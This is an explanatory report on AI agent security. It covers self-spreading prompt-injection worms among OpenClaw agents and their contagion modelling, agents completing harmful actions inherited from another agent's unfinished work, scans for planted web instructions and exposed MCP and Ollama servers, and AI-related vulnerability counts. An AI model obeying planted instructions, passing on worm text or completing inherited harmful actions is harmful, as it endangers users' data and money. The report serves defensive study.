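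Few owners seem to use these controls. In April 2026 the researchers collected 104 publicly indexed OpenClaw configuration files from GitHub, of which 82 were readable. None turned on sandboxing, and only three restricted commands. The files included 36 backups of settings that people had used and 14 active deployments. None of these 50 had either control. Of the 36 backups, 29 required a login to reach the agent, so their owners had thought about security. But a login doesn't stop the worm, because it arrives in messages that the agent already accepts.

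The 14 are a small sample, and people who publish their settings may be less careful than those who keep them private. Even if the sample were random, up to 23% of active deployments could have had sandboxing on. Convenience probably explains some of the neglect. One owner, who reported that approving commands took 20 to 30 minutes a day, went back to an older version. Zhang and colleagues recommend that OpenClaw turn sandboxing on by default.

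Other defences act on the messages between agents. Lee and Tiwari labelled each message with the name of the agent that wrote it. The labels did little alone, but they stopped every attack when combined with marks that separated users' text from agents' text. However, the attacks were handwritten, and an automated search might find one that works. An updated version of *Here Comes The AI Worm* proposes a filter that checks whether a model's output closely resembles its input. This suits a worm that copies itself exactly, but would probably be weaker against one that changes its wording.

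*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 kinds of attack on a system of six cooperating agents. Four changes to the system's design reduced the attacks' success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. If the chance of infection at each contact fell by the same factor, an outbreak would die out as long as each infected agent would have infected fewer than about 7 others, on average, without the changes.

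### The projection for 40,000 agents

Zhang and colleagues used their success rates to project an outbreak among 40,000 OpenClaw agents, the number the project reported as active in April 2026. They assumed that every agent meets five others in each cycle and that owners clean 5% of infected agents per cycle. In the projection, the infected share levels off at between 95% and 97%, depending on the model. With Minimax-M2.5, it comes close to that level in seven or eight cycles.

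The paper uses the label R0 for two different quantities. One is the number of contacts multiplied by the success rate, which is 5 × 0.84 = 4.20 for Minimax-M2.5. This is the number of new infections per infected agent in one cycle (kβ in the SIS model), and it excludes the effect of cleaning. With 5% cleaned per cycle, R0 in the usual sense would be 4.20/0.05 = 84 for Minimax-M2.5 and 40 for Kimi-K2.5.

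The second quantity is ln(1 + kβ) / −ln(1 − γ), which ranges from 21 for Kimi-K2.5 to 32 for Minimax-M2.5. It converts growth and cleaning per cycle into continuous rates because, at such high rates, the simple formula can give more new infections in one cycle than there are uninfected agents. All these values are far above 1, so the choice of formula hardly affects the main projection. It matters more when owners clean half the infected agents each cycle. The paper's formula then gives a long-run infected share of 37% to 58%, compared with 75% to 88% from the simple one.

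The estimates depend more on the inputs than on the formula. The success rates allow three attempts per victim. With first attempts only, Kimi-K2.5's new infections per cycle would fall from 2.0 to 1.1. The model also assumes five contacts, each with an agent that has default settings and gives the infected agent up to three conversations. Zhang and colleagues expect a real worm to spread more slowly, because real channels carry other traffic, people may notice odd requests, and some owners change the defaults.

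The strongest assumption is that each of the 40,000 agents is equally likely to meet any other. If the agents instead belonged to closed groups of six, such as small teams with a shared chat, each would still have five contacts, but a worm that started in one group could infect at most six agents. OpenClaw is a personal assistant, and many copies may never share a channel with another agent. Exchange within small circles also slowed the computer viruses of the early 1990s.

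Real groups are not closed, however. An agent in several channels can carry the worm between them, and a popular add-on can reach many groups at once. Small groups give the least protection against the add-on route, which had the highest success rate. But the marketplace's operator could remove a malicious package for everyone, a form of cleaning that the projection leaves out.

If the projection's assumptions did hold, an outbreak would not die out until between 97% and 99% of agents were sandboxed. Making sandboxing the default setting might achieve that, but voluntary adoption probably would not.

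### Spread between different products

In May 2026, Zha and Wang tested whether a mix of agent products would slow a worm, as a mix of operating systems slows a conventional one (*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, 2026). They used three open-source agent frameworks, which they left unnamed while the developers worked on repairs. After one hostile message, the worm spread over three hops, both within each framework and between different ones, without further human action. Agents in all three frameworks save notes and later reread them on a schedule, and the worm relied on this feature.

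An automated search of the frameworks' code found 31 places where saved text could later influence the model. In 26 of them, the text reached the model as part of a user's request. Models followed the text more often when it appeared there than when it appeared in their standing instructions.

Zha and Wang also had language models improve the worm's text so that it would still work after agents summarised or paraphrased it. They report that the improved text worked better than the original but publish no rates. The decay that shortened AgentWorm's message chains may therefore be a weakness of that worm's text, and defenders can't rely on such decay.

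For most of its results, the study reports only that an attack worked at least once. It gives success rates for two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both 100%, but omits the number of trials. The results are good evidence that a worm can spread from one product to another, but they can't be used to estimate how often it would.

In permission tests on one framework, which did not report rates, turning off messaging stopped the spread but left the first agent infected. Turning off file writing prevented lasting infection, but the agent could still pass the instruction on. An agent was safe only if it could neither send messages nor write files, and those limits left it of little use.

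The proposed defence tracks which files have been influenced by outside text. It prevents an agent with risky powers from rereading those files, and removes risky powers from an agent that has just read outside material. In tests on one framework it blocked every attack, and a mathematical proof shows that no worm of this type can persist if the tracking misses nothing. The defence may greatly hinder ordinary use, since sending messages counts as a risky power and an assistant's main job is often to read a message and answer it. The researchers report that normal work continued but have not yet published measurements of the delay.

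### Inheriting another agent's work

Harmful behaviour can also pass between agents without a self-copying instruction. Wu and colleagues at Tencent studied what happens when one agent takes over another's unsafe work, prompted by reports that OpenAI's agents had shared plans on messageboards, including during the July 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face. Their test, RogueHandoff-20, appeared in September 2026 and has 20 scenarios drawn from tasks such as software release, refunds and medical communication.

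Each model faced every scenario in three forms: an ordinary task, a direct request to do something harmful, and unfinished work in which another agent had already accepted that request. A version of Alibaba's Qwen model with weakened refusals had produced the unfinished work, which ended just before the harmful action. The tested model then took over with only a message to continue. The results are based on a protected log of the model's actions, so harmful remarks alone did not count. The table shows how often each model carried out the harmful action.

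| Model | Ordinary task | Direct harmful request | Inherited harmful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

GLM-5.3 refused or failed to carry out most harmful actions when asked directly, but it completed more than half of the same actions when they appeared as work in progress. For Qwen, the difference was only one scenario, because it obeyed nearly every direct request. A model sold as GPT-5.5 through a third party completed 21% of the actions when asked directly and 53% when they appeared as work in progress, although the researchers had to convert the unfinished action into plain text for it.

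The unfinished action seems to have had the strongest influence. When Wu and colleagues cut the inherited history short, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no harm, though it never completed the task safely. GLM-5.3-Flash did harm in six of 60 shortened cases, and in all six the cut had left a complete tool request in place. A system that passes work between agents could therefore drop pending actions and make the new agent obtain fresh permission. Wu and colleagues recommend fresh permission but have not tested how well it works.

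Each model attempted each scenario only once per condition. No harm occurred in 20 ordinary tasks, but the true rate could still be as high as about 14%, so the test can't show how often an agent would start such behaviour by itself. The unsafe histories were also synthetic, and no agent passed anything to a third agent. Wu and colleagues say they have not demonstrated a self-sustaining cascade.

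### Measured and assumed parts of the contagion model

The evidence is strongest for β, the chance of infection per contact. AgentWorm gives a figure for complete infections on real software, including the step of passing the instruction on. The five models it tested date from early 2026 or before, and none is among the closed models that now best resist planted instructions.

The recovery rate, γ, has only partly been measured. OpenClaw agents did not clean themselves, so recovery depends on people or outside software, and nobody has measured how long either would take to find an infected agent. The 5% and 50% in the projection are guesses that span a wide range.

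Researchers have not measured the number of contacts, k, or established which agents contact each other. Gu and colleagues assigned contacts at random, and Zhang and colleagues assumed five. Wu and colleagues showed that hidden paths between agents can exist, but did not show how often agents use them.

These gaps reduce to one number, how many other agents an infected agent contacts before someone cleans it. At AgentWorm's average success rate of 63%, an outbreak can grow if an infected agent contacts two uninfected, unprotected agents. At a success rate of 1%, it would need to contact more than 100. Counting those contacts would require logs from a working network of agents. Wu and colleagues propose an experiment that records which agent read each message and what it did next, to distinguish real transmission from several agents independently making the same mistake.

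## Scans of the internet for exposed AI systems and planted instructions

Researchers have scanned the internet to try to estimate how many AI systems a stranger could reach directly and how often an agent would come across hostile text in ordinary use. Laboratory tests cannot show either, because the researchers put the hostile text in front of the agent themselves.

### What a scan can detect

One kind of scan searches copies of public web pages for planted instructions. The copies usually come from Common Crawl, a free archive that publishes a snapshot of two to three billion pages each month. The other kind contacts internet addresses and records which programs answer. Shodan and Censys, search engines for internet-connected machines, do this continuously and let researchers search the results.

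Both kinds of scan miss a lot. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, anything behind a login, and all email, which the attacker used to reach the office assistant described earlier. A site's operator can also show hostile text only to AI agents and a harmless page to the archive. Keyword searches miss new wording and instructions inside images. Scans for servers can't reach private networks or MCP servers that run on a user's own computer.

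Counts of planted instructions are therefore probably too low. Counts of exposed servers can be too high, because they may include duplicates, decoys set up to attract attackers, and test machines with nothing valuable on them.

### Planted instructions on public web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They took phrases typical of prompt injection from earlier research and varied the wording to get 3,963 search phrases, which matched in 27,860 places.

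Many matches came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection. The researchers grouped similar matches and reviewed them by hand. They accepted matches in HTTP headers (technical notes that a server sends with a page and browsers don't display) as genuine without this review. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages. In this archive, about one page in 124,000 contained a planted instruction of any kind, compared with the one in 10,000 documents assumed to be hostile in the earlier example of an agent reading 1,000 documents a day.

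Site operators, not intruders, had planted 80.6% of these instructions on their own sites, more than half of them in HTTP headers. Another 17.6% were in material that people had posted on someone else's platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in comments and similar contributions from users.

To study the instructions' purposes, the researchers added 3,312 they had found through Shodan and Censys, for a total of 15,387. More than half were meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them return random numbers or other rubbish. About 4,100 were meant to stop AI from reusing personal information or copyrighted work, and about 3,100 were meant to expose bots, for example by telling any AI that filled in a form to include a particular word. About 1,500 promoted a product, website or person. Only 13, on ten pages, were meant to steal data. Some instructions had more than one purpose.

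Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, but a website operator who feeds junk to AI crawlers may only want to keep them away. The researchers see most of the activity as a conflict between publishers and automated data collection. The total is therefore a poor measure of crime, although an instruction meant for crawlers could also disrupt someone's personal AI assistant.

Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained a planted instruction in that copy. This figure leaves out instructions that people removed before October 2025, so it doesn't measure how long a typical instruction lasts. When the researchers revisited the pages in January 2026, about a third of the instructions in the pages' HTML elements had disappeared.

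### Whether models obeyed them

Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the instructions on 13 models. They asked each model to summarise the page containing each instruction and supplied the page in four forms: plain text, HTML code, a structured snapshot of the page as a browser shows it, and the server's complete response. They checked all 5,200 results by hand.

The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs when given plain text, 1.1% when given HTML or a snapshot, and 0.2% when given the complete response. The highest rate was 8%, for small models reading plain text. Of the planted instructions, 87% were hidden from human readers, and page structure probably lowers the rate by showing the model that the text is hidden.

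Failed runs lowered the measured rates but probably explain little of the drop. A fifth of the HTML runs and a quarter of the complete-response runs failed because the page was too long for some models, yet leaving out the failed runs raises the HTML rate only from 1.1% to about 1.4%. The plain-text rate may also be too low, because converting a page to plain text removes its headers, so an instruction planted only there would never have reached the model.

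These instructions succeeded far less often than most laboratory attacks, but they were mostly crude, and few were tailored to a particular model. Closed models, such as OpenAI's, followed the instructions in only 0.6% of runs and pointed them out in a quarter of runs. In six runs, a model recognised the instruction as malicious but still followed it.

At these rates, an AI system that read random public pages as plain text would obey a planted instruction about once in three million pages. If all AI systems together read a billion such pages a day, they would obey about 300 planted instructions a day, very few of them involving theft. The test covered only summaries, so it doesn't show whether an agent with tools would have taken a harmful action.

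### A fast rise from a low level

Google published a similar search in April 2026. Its researchers looked for known phrases in several Common Crawl snapshots, used the company's Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, advice to AI systems on how to summarise a page, attempts to promote a business, and attempts to keep AI agents away.

A few instructions were designed to steal data, and some would have deleted the files of anyone whose AI assistant followed them. Most of these looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and Google saw little use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025. Even so, malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

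Planted instructions can increase quickly and still be rare because the rise started from a very small number. If the total number of planted instructions in Khodayari and colleagues' study had increased by 32%, the rate would have gone from about eight pages per million to fewer than 11. If the rate rose by 32% every three months, it would triple each year and reach one page in 10,000 in a little over two years.

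Two dates are not enough to establish such a trend, however, and Google published no counts. An increase from 25 pages to 33 would also be 32%, and could easily be chance. A single site can also change the total. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, one template accounted for 1,463 pages on two hosts.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes 12 cases of planted instructions from the company's monitoring data. In one, a page selling glasses with a fake discount contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI advertising checker approve it. Other pages contained instructions for agents to buy running shoes or send $5,000 to an online payment account.

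Some people are trying to use prompt injection for fraud, but these cases don't show that anyone has succeeded. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a working advertising checker. It rates severity by what would happen if an agent obeyed, so a hidden request to delete a database counts as critical even without evidence that an agent with access to a database ever read it. The most common aims in Unit 42's data were producing irrelevant output (28.6%), destroying data (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%). Unit 42 gives no total, so these shares don't measure how common the attacks are.

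Another security company, Forcepoint, also found attempts at payment fraud, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Several sites used the same templates, which Forcepoint took as a sign of organised tools. Shared templates are weak evidence of organisation, because people also copy from one another. In Khodayari and colleagues' collection, 54 templates accounted for 95% of all instructions, but the researchers found no sign of coordination. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

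### MCP servers open to strangers

If an MCP server is open to the internet and requires no login, a stranger can use its tools directly, without misleading a model. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 28,715 possible MCP servers through Shodan and a similar search engine, FOFA. They sent each one the protocol's opening message, and 7,973 replied as MCP servers. They checked 100 of these at random and found that only one was not an MCP server.

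Of the 7,973 servers, 40.6% let anyone use their tools without a login. Another 29% required a fixed key or password, and 30.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program limited access to their accounts without revealing their passwords. Most of the open servers in a random sample were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one, which a company had meant for internal use, was connected to its customer database and exposed more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The researchers reported the problem, but their paper does not establish whether anyone else had read the records.

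Servers with a login had problems too. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in all. Many could let an attacker take over a user's account, for example after the user clicked a malicious link. The 119 were about 5% of the OAuth servers, because the researchers had to leave out those that required manual registration, failed to connect or belonged to closed company systems. They also removed 387 duplicates from the 1,118 servers that offered automatic registration. If duplicates are as common elsewhere, the 7,973 servers represent considerably fewer separate services.

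*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) went further by testing how servers responded to hostile input. In four scans in July 2026, Padilla, an independent researcher, confirmed 640 MCP servers and tested 414 of them, finding 68 flaws serious enough to report. One server was vulnerable to SQL injection. Another could apparently be made to contact an internal cloud service that gives out passwords. It took 11.9 seconds to reply instead of 0.3, which suggests that it tried to connect but doesn't prove that it would have returned a password. Padilla deliberately stopped before taking any data, so the study shows opportunities for harm but no actual victims.

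Padilla found that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, but a server without OAuth may still require a key. In the only scan with a reported count, 106 of 464 servers (23%) needed no credentials. Padilla also excluded servers that rejected the first contact for lack of a login, which removed many of the better-protected ones from the test. By the same measure, about 70% of the servers in Zhou and colleagues' study lacked OAuth.

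Padilla also counted 687 tools that appeared to run system commands for anyone who asked. Such a tool could give a stranger control of the machine. Several of these tools may belong to one server, so probably fewer than 687 machines are at risk.

Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (42%) were gone three days later, but only nine of the 41 that Padilla rated critical were gone. Padilla suggests that the riskiest servers last longer because people use them for real work, while many of the others are experiments.

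### Exposed model servers

Many people run language models on their own machines with Ollama, a free program. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. It requires no password unless the owner adds one, so a stranger can then use the model and may be able to read private material connected to it.

Published counts of exposed Ollama servers range from about 1,000 to more than 300,000, partly because they measure different things. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) counted servers on a single day, then removed likely decoys and sent the rest two harmless questions. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, counted every server seen over 293 days. Marr's *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* reports a scan by the security company Intruder. According to The Hacker News (2026), Intruder found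 its targets through public records of website certificates. The largest figure comes from the security company Cyera, reported in ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026).

| Source | Basis of the count | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | Visible on one day in September 2025 | 21,100 |
| Censys | The same day, without likely decoys | 10,600 |
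| Censys | Answered at least one question | 1,500 |
| SentinelLABS | Seen at least once in 293 days | 175,108 |
| SentinelLABS | Persistent core | 23,000 |
| Marr | Exposed to the internet | More than 5,200 |
| Marr | Exposed without a login | 1,652 |
| ThaiCERT, citing Cyera | Exposed to the internet, May 2026 | More than 300,000 |

Only 7% of the servers in Censys's first count, or 1,500, answered a question. This is a minimum for the number that work, because some of the others may have been too slow to reply. In SentinelLABS's data, 36% of the servers appeared only once. An attacker could therefore use far fewer servers on a given day than the largest totals suggest.

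In September 2025, the security group Cisco Talos found 1,139 Ollama servers through Shodan. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, by insecurestack, repeated the search in April 2026 and found more than 25,000, a 22-fold increase. Better detection by Shodan could explain most of this increase, since Censys had already found 21,100 servers in September 2025, though insecurestack argues that it can't explain all of it.

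The share of servers without a login varies widely between products. Marr found no login on about 32% of Ollama servers and 8% of those running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. For Open WebUI, a chat interface for AI models, the share was 0.2%. An earlier survey, *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025), sampled 384 Ollama services and, without logging in, got a list of models from 75% and generated text from 57%. Default settings probably explain much of the difference between products, since many owners never change them, as with sandboxing in OpenClaw.

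SentinelLABS found that 48% of Ollama servers advertised support for tools, and considers open servers with tools the most serious danger. Tool support means that the model can request a tool, but other software still has to run it, so the share of servers that could take actions for a stranger is probably lower. Thousands of unrelated people run these servers, but 48% use models compressed in the same format, so a flaw in how such models process text could affect many servers at once.

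### Evidence of abuse

In June 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig observed an attacker running an attack program through an exposed Ollama model server that had no login. The program made hundreds of requests to the model for each attack, and the server's owner bore the cost. In March 2026, Zenity Labs recorded someone connecting an exposed server to a kit of more than 150 attack tools. In another case, its sensors blocked an attempt to attack a real target through a model server.

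In these cases, the attackers wanted a free model to use against other people. The owner of the AI system they used might notice only a slower machine or a higher bill. The reports show that such abuse happens, but they cover too few cases to estimate what share of exposed servers attackers use.

Attackers can find new servers quickly because they use the same search engines as researchers. Pillar Security traced a campaign against exposed model and MCP servers and found that attempts began within hours after a server appeared in Shodan or Censys. Even a server that stays online for only three days may therefore be attacked.

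## Counts of recorded vulnerabilities

A stranger who reaches an exposed AI server may still need to exploit a flaw in its software to take control of it. The main public record of such flaws is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue, whose entries are called CVEs. Published counts of AI-related CVEs for 2024 range from 4 to 1,583. Security companies often present growth in the number of these entries as a sign of growing danger, but the number can rise simply because people are looking harder for flaws.

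### How a flaw becomes an entry

Before a flaw gets a CVE number, someone has to find and report it. An organisation with authority to issue the numbers then decides whether the flaw qualifies and, if it does, publishes a description. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) reports that more than 400 organisations number the flaws in their own products. Others, such as GitHub and the security company VulnCheck, also number flaws in other people's software. Many entries get a severity score from 0 to 10, where 7 or more is high and 9 or more is critical.

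The catalogue of recorded vulnerabilities suits ordinary software flaws, which have a definite cause and a fix. Leaving a model server open without a password is dangerous, but it normally gets no entry because the software is working as designed. Prompt injection gets an entry only when somebody reports a particular product that lets it do damage.

Reporting habits also affect the totals. Jericho (2026) explains in *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* that the team behind the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, issues CVE numbers on the principle that "any bug could be a security bug", knowing that some will not be real vulnerabilities. The Linux developer gregkh's tally for the first half of 2026 gave Linux 2,308 entries, Google 1,752, Microsoft 843 and the AI assistant OpenClaw 495. A company that kept its flaws quiet would look safer than OpenClaw in this tally. gregkh praised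 OpenClaw for taking responsibility and complained that other companies report only the flaws they feel like reporting.

A single search for flaws can also raise a year's total. AI-related entries rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, mostly because Google systematically checked its own machine-learning library, TensorFlow, according to *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues. TensorFlow had not become more dangerous, and users who installed the fixes were safer than before.

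### What counts as an AI vulnerability

Girnus and colleagues at TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, filtered 330,239 entries by keyword, had a language model check the matches, and counted 2,130 AI-related entries for 2025. In *State of AI Vulnerability 2025*, Jordan (2025) searched only for flaws in AI frameworks and products built on them, and had found 13 partway through that year. Wallarm, a company that sells security for the interfaces between programs, counted more than 400 for 2024. Jordan criticises that count for including almost any flaw near such an interface. Jordan's own count for 2024 was four, all of them prompt injection.

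| Source | What it counted | Period | Entries | Counter's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | AI frameworks and products | 2024 | 4 | Security vendor |
| Jordan | The same | Part of 2025 | 13 | Security vendor |
| Wallarm, cited by Jordan | AI and many program interfaces | 2024 | More than 400 | Security vendor |
| Girnus and colleagues | AI software, machine-learning libraries, graphics-chip drivers | 2024 | 1,583 | Security vendor |
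| Girnus and colleagues | The same | 2025 | 2,130 | Security vendor |
| Girnus and colleagues | MCP servers only | 2025 | 95 | Security vendor |
| He and colleagues | MCP servers, clients and development kits | January 2025 to February 2026 | 24 | Staff of Visa and a security vendor |
| Maugeri | AI supply chain and attacks on AI | 2021 to 2025 | About 2,000 | Academic study |
| Kaspersky | AI and language-model services | April to June 2026 | 935 | Security vendor |

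Graphics chips and other AI hardware, including their drivers, account for 51.4% of the 6,086 entries TrendAI counted from 2018 to 2025. A flaw in a graphics driver can affect a company that runs models on its own servers, but it can also affect a gaming computer that has never run one. TrendAI's category for language-model tools and applications matches deployed AI systems more closely. It had 756 entries in 2025, up from 419 in 2024.

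Jordan's narrow list also has errors. It includes a crash in ASUS AI Suite 3, a PC hardware-tuning program that has little to do with AI beyond its name, and leaves out hundreds of ordinary flaws in AI applications that could let an attacker in.

The academic figure falls between these extremes. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a group of AI agents to classify about 128,000 entries and judged 1.57% relevant to AI. Two-thirds of these were traditional flaws in AI's supply chain. The rest, about 0.52% of all entries, involved attacks on AI itself. TrendAI's figures for the same five years give a share of 3.3%, about twice Maugeri's.

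Keyword searches can easily miscount MCP flaws. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) found 119 records that mentioned MCP, of which 108 were valid entries. In 72 of those, the letters stood for something else, such as a type of chip packaging. Removing passing mentions and incomplete records left 24 flaws. TrendAI counts 102 MCP entries, with 95 in 2025 and none in 2024, so the other seven date from before the protocol existed. The 95 probably include false matches too, though they may also include real flaws that the paper's strict filter dropped.

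Of the 24 flaws, 21 were high or critical in severity. Most were familiar programming errors, such as passing a user's input to the operating system without checking it, and an attacker could exploit many of them without misleading a model. The dates in the data from He and colleagues cannot show a trend, because records that gave only a year were dated January.

### A tenfold rise in two quarters

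Kaspersky (2026) counted 935 vulnerabilities in AI and language-model services in the second quarter of 2026, ten times as many as in the fourth quarter of 2025. Its database also draws on GitHub's advisories and a Russian government catalogue, so some of the 935 may have no CVE number. The earlier quarter's figure must have been about 94, a rate of fewer than 400 a year, so Kaspersky's definition is much narrower than TrendAI's. Combining the two series would produce a false trend.

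Part of the rise comes from one new product, OpenClaw, which had more than 200 CVEs in the second quarter, according to Kaspersky's *Exploits and vulnerabilities in Q2 2026* (2026). Without them, the increase would still be nearly eightfold. Critical flaws rose more slowly, almost fivefold to 119, so their share of the total fell from about a quarter to an eighth.

The count could rise tenfold even if the average AI product were as secure as before, for example if researchers examined five times as many products and found twice as many of the flaws in each. Kaspersky attributes the increase partly to AI tools that search for flaws, but it also blames developers of AI products for putting new features ahead of security. Both explanations could be true, and the count alone isn't enough to separate their effects.

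### Flaws traced to AI-written code

The counts so far cover vulnerabilities in AI systems. Researchers at Georgia Tech instead count entries for flaws that AI coding tools introduced into any kind of software. Their project, the Vibe Security Radar, is named after vibe coding, in which a person has an AI write a program and hardly reads the code.

The Radar starts from a public advisory, finds the commit, or saved change, that fixed the flaw, and then searches the project's history for the commit that introduced the flaw. If that earlier commit carries an AI tool's signature, such as a co-author tag or a bot's email address, AI agents examine the code and its history to judge whether the AI-written part caused the flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports six such flaws in January 2026, 15 in February and at least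 35 in March.

Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports about 18 cases over seven months of 2025, bringing the total to 74. Georgia Tech SSLab's later *Vibe Security Radar* dashboard shows 78 cases up to 24 March, 43 of them rated high or critical in severity, so the March figure was probably incomplete when the researchers first announced it.

The total number of new CVEs rose by only 38% between January and March, so growth of the catalogue explains little of the Radar's sixfold increase. A few projects may explain more of it. OpenClaw, whose developers rely heavily on AI, accounts for about 20 of the confirmed cases and five of the ten most recent entries on the dashboard.

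Claude Code appears most often in the Radar's results, partly because it always signs its commits. GitHub Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace. Suppose two tools each introduce 100 flaws, but one signs 90% of its work and the other 5%. The Radar would attribute about 90 flaws to the first tool and five to the second, though they are equally risky. If developers then chose the tool with the lower count, they would be no safer and would lose the record of what AI wrote.

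Hanqing Zhao, the project's founder, estimates the true number of cases at five to ten times the number detected, or roughly 400 to 700. Zhao extrapolated from projects such as OpenClaw, which had over 300 advisories but whose authors had removed most traces of AI tools. The multiplier is an informed guess, because nobody has established how many of those flaws were in AI-written code.

In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Zhao argues that the low count can't mean AI writes safe code. Claude Code alone appears in more than 4% of public commits on GitHub, while the Radar links AI to only 74 of about 50,000 public vulnerabilities. Zhao is right that the Radar misses many cases, since it found a fix for only 24% of the advisories it scanned. The 78 cases make up 0.7% of the roughly 11,200 advisories with a fix, four times their share of all advisories.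 But many flaws disclosed in 2026 are in code that people wrote before coding agents existed, so AI's share would be small at first even if AI code were no safer than human code.

The same delay affects comparisons with repairs. Segal and colleagues found signs of AI in the fixes for 469 advisories, six times the Radar's 78, but a fix is always new, while the flaw it repairs may be decades old. Segal and colleagues also covered six more months of 2026 than the Radar did.

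### Growth of the whole catalogue

The CVE catalogue gained about 48,000 entries in 2025. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November, and that the tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning. If AI-related entries had kept the 4.4% share that TrendAI found for 2025, there would already be about 4,400 of them. That is more than the 2,800 to 3,600 that TrendAI forecast for all of 2026, so a total well above the forecast would not show that AI software was getting worse faster than other software.

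The 2026 total was higher than specialists expected. In February, FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, forecast a median of 59,427 entries for the year, with a 90% range from 30,012 to 117,673 (Infosecurity Magazine, *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*, 2026). It also considered 70,000 to 100,000 "entirely possible" (Computer Weekly, 2026). At mid-year, FIRST expected roughly 66,000 (APNIC, *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch*, 2026). The year's count passed that figure in September (DefectDojo, *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning*, 2026).

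Even if it did so on September 1, the average pace from then until mid-November would bring the year's total to between 118,000 and 123,000, just above the top of FIRST's original range. Some accounts of the mid-year update say entries were running 46% above forecast. That percentage comes from Gamblin, a member of FIRST's forecasting team, who used a baseline of 43,757 for the year instead of the published median. The revised forecast was only about 10% above that median.

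In May, Gamblin attributed the early growth mostly to record-keeping. GitHub issued 4,313 vulnerability numbers between January and April, compared with 785 in the same months of 2025, and VulnCheck's total rose from 26 to 837. Some of GitHub's numbers went to old advisories that had never had one, which raised the count without adding to the danger.

However, record-keeping doesn't explain the growth at large software makers. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) found that entries had risen 563% for Google's Chrome browser and 170% for the Apache projects by mid-May. GitHub also told VulnCheck that its increase was spread over many reporters and projects (AppSec Adventures, *The First CVE Wave*, 2026). The wide range of reporters suggests that many of the reports were new, although a backfill could also involve many projects.

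The later figures are even harder to explain by changes in record-keeping. Epoch AI (2026) counted only high- and critical-severity entries from 21 major organisations, which excludes the entries GitHub numbers for flaws in other people's software. The count reached about 2,500 in July, roughly five times the monthly record before Anthropic announced its bug-finding model Claude Mythos in April. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers thinks AI-assisted searching is causing most of the overall increase, although VulnCheck credits Anthropic with only 442 entries.

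If AI is mainly uncovering old flaws, the number of recorded vulnerabilities can rise while the number of unrepaired flaws falls. Researchers at Cisco Talos expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through the old code (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). A continued rise after that would be better evidence than the current surge that people are adding new flaws faster than before.

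### Exploited flaws and the time attackers need

Attackers use only a small fraction of the flaws in the catalogue. Miravi's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports VulnCheck's finding that attackers had exploited 422 of the flaws published in 2025, about 1%. Microsoft released 1,415 advisories in October 2026, up from about 100 a month before June, and attackers had exploited one of the 1,415.

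Counts of exploited flaws have risen, though they disagree on how fast:

- The US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities grew 37% faster than a year earlier, while all published CVEs rose 105%, according to Hinton's report on Talos.
- Google's threat researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, as Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports. At that pace, the total for 2026 would be about two-thirds higher.
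- VulnCheck's exploited share has stayed at about 1.4%, according to Cornelißen. A steady share of a doubled total means about twice as many exploited flaws.

An exploited flaw may affect one victim or thousands, so these counts don't measure the number of attacks. In Kaspersky's data, the numbers of Windows and Linux users who encountered an exploit both fell slightly in the second quarter of 2026, with the Windows number at its lowest level in 18 months. The data cover only people who use Kaspersky's products, but they show that disclosures can reach a record high without more people being attacked.

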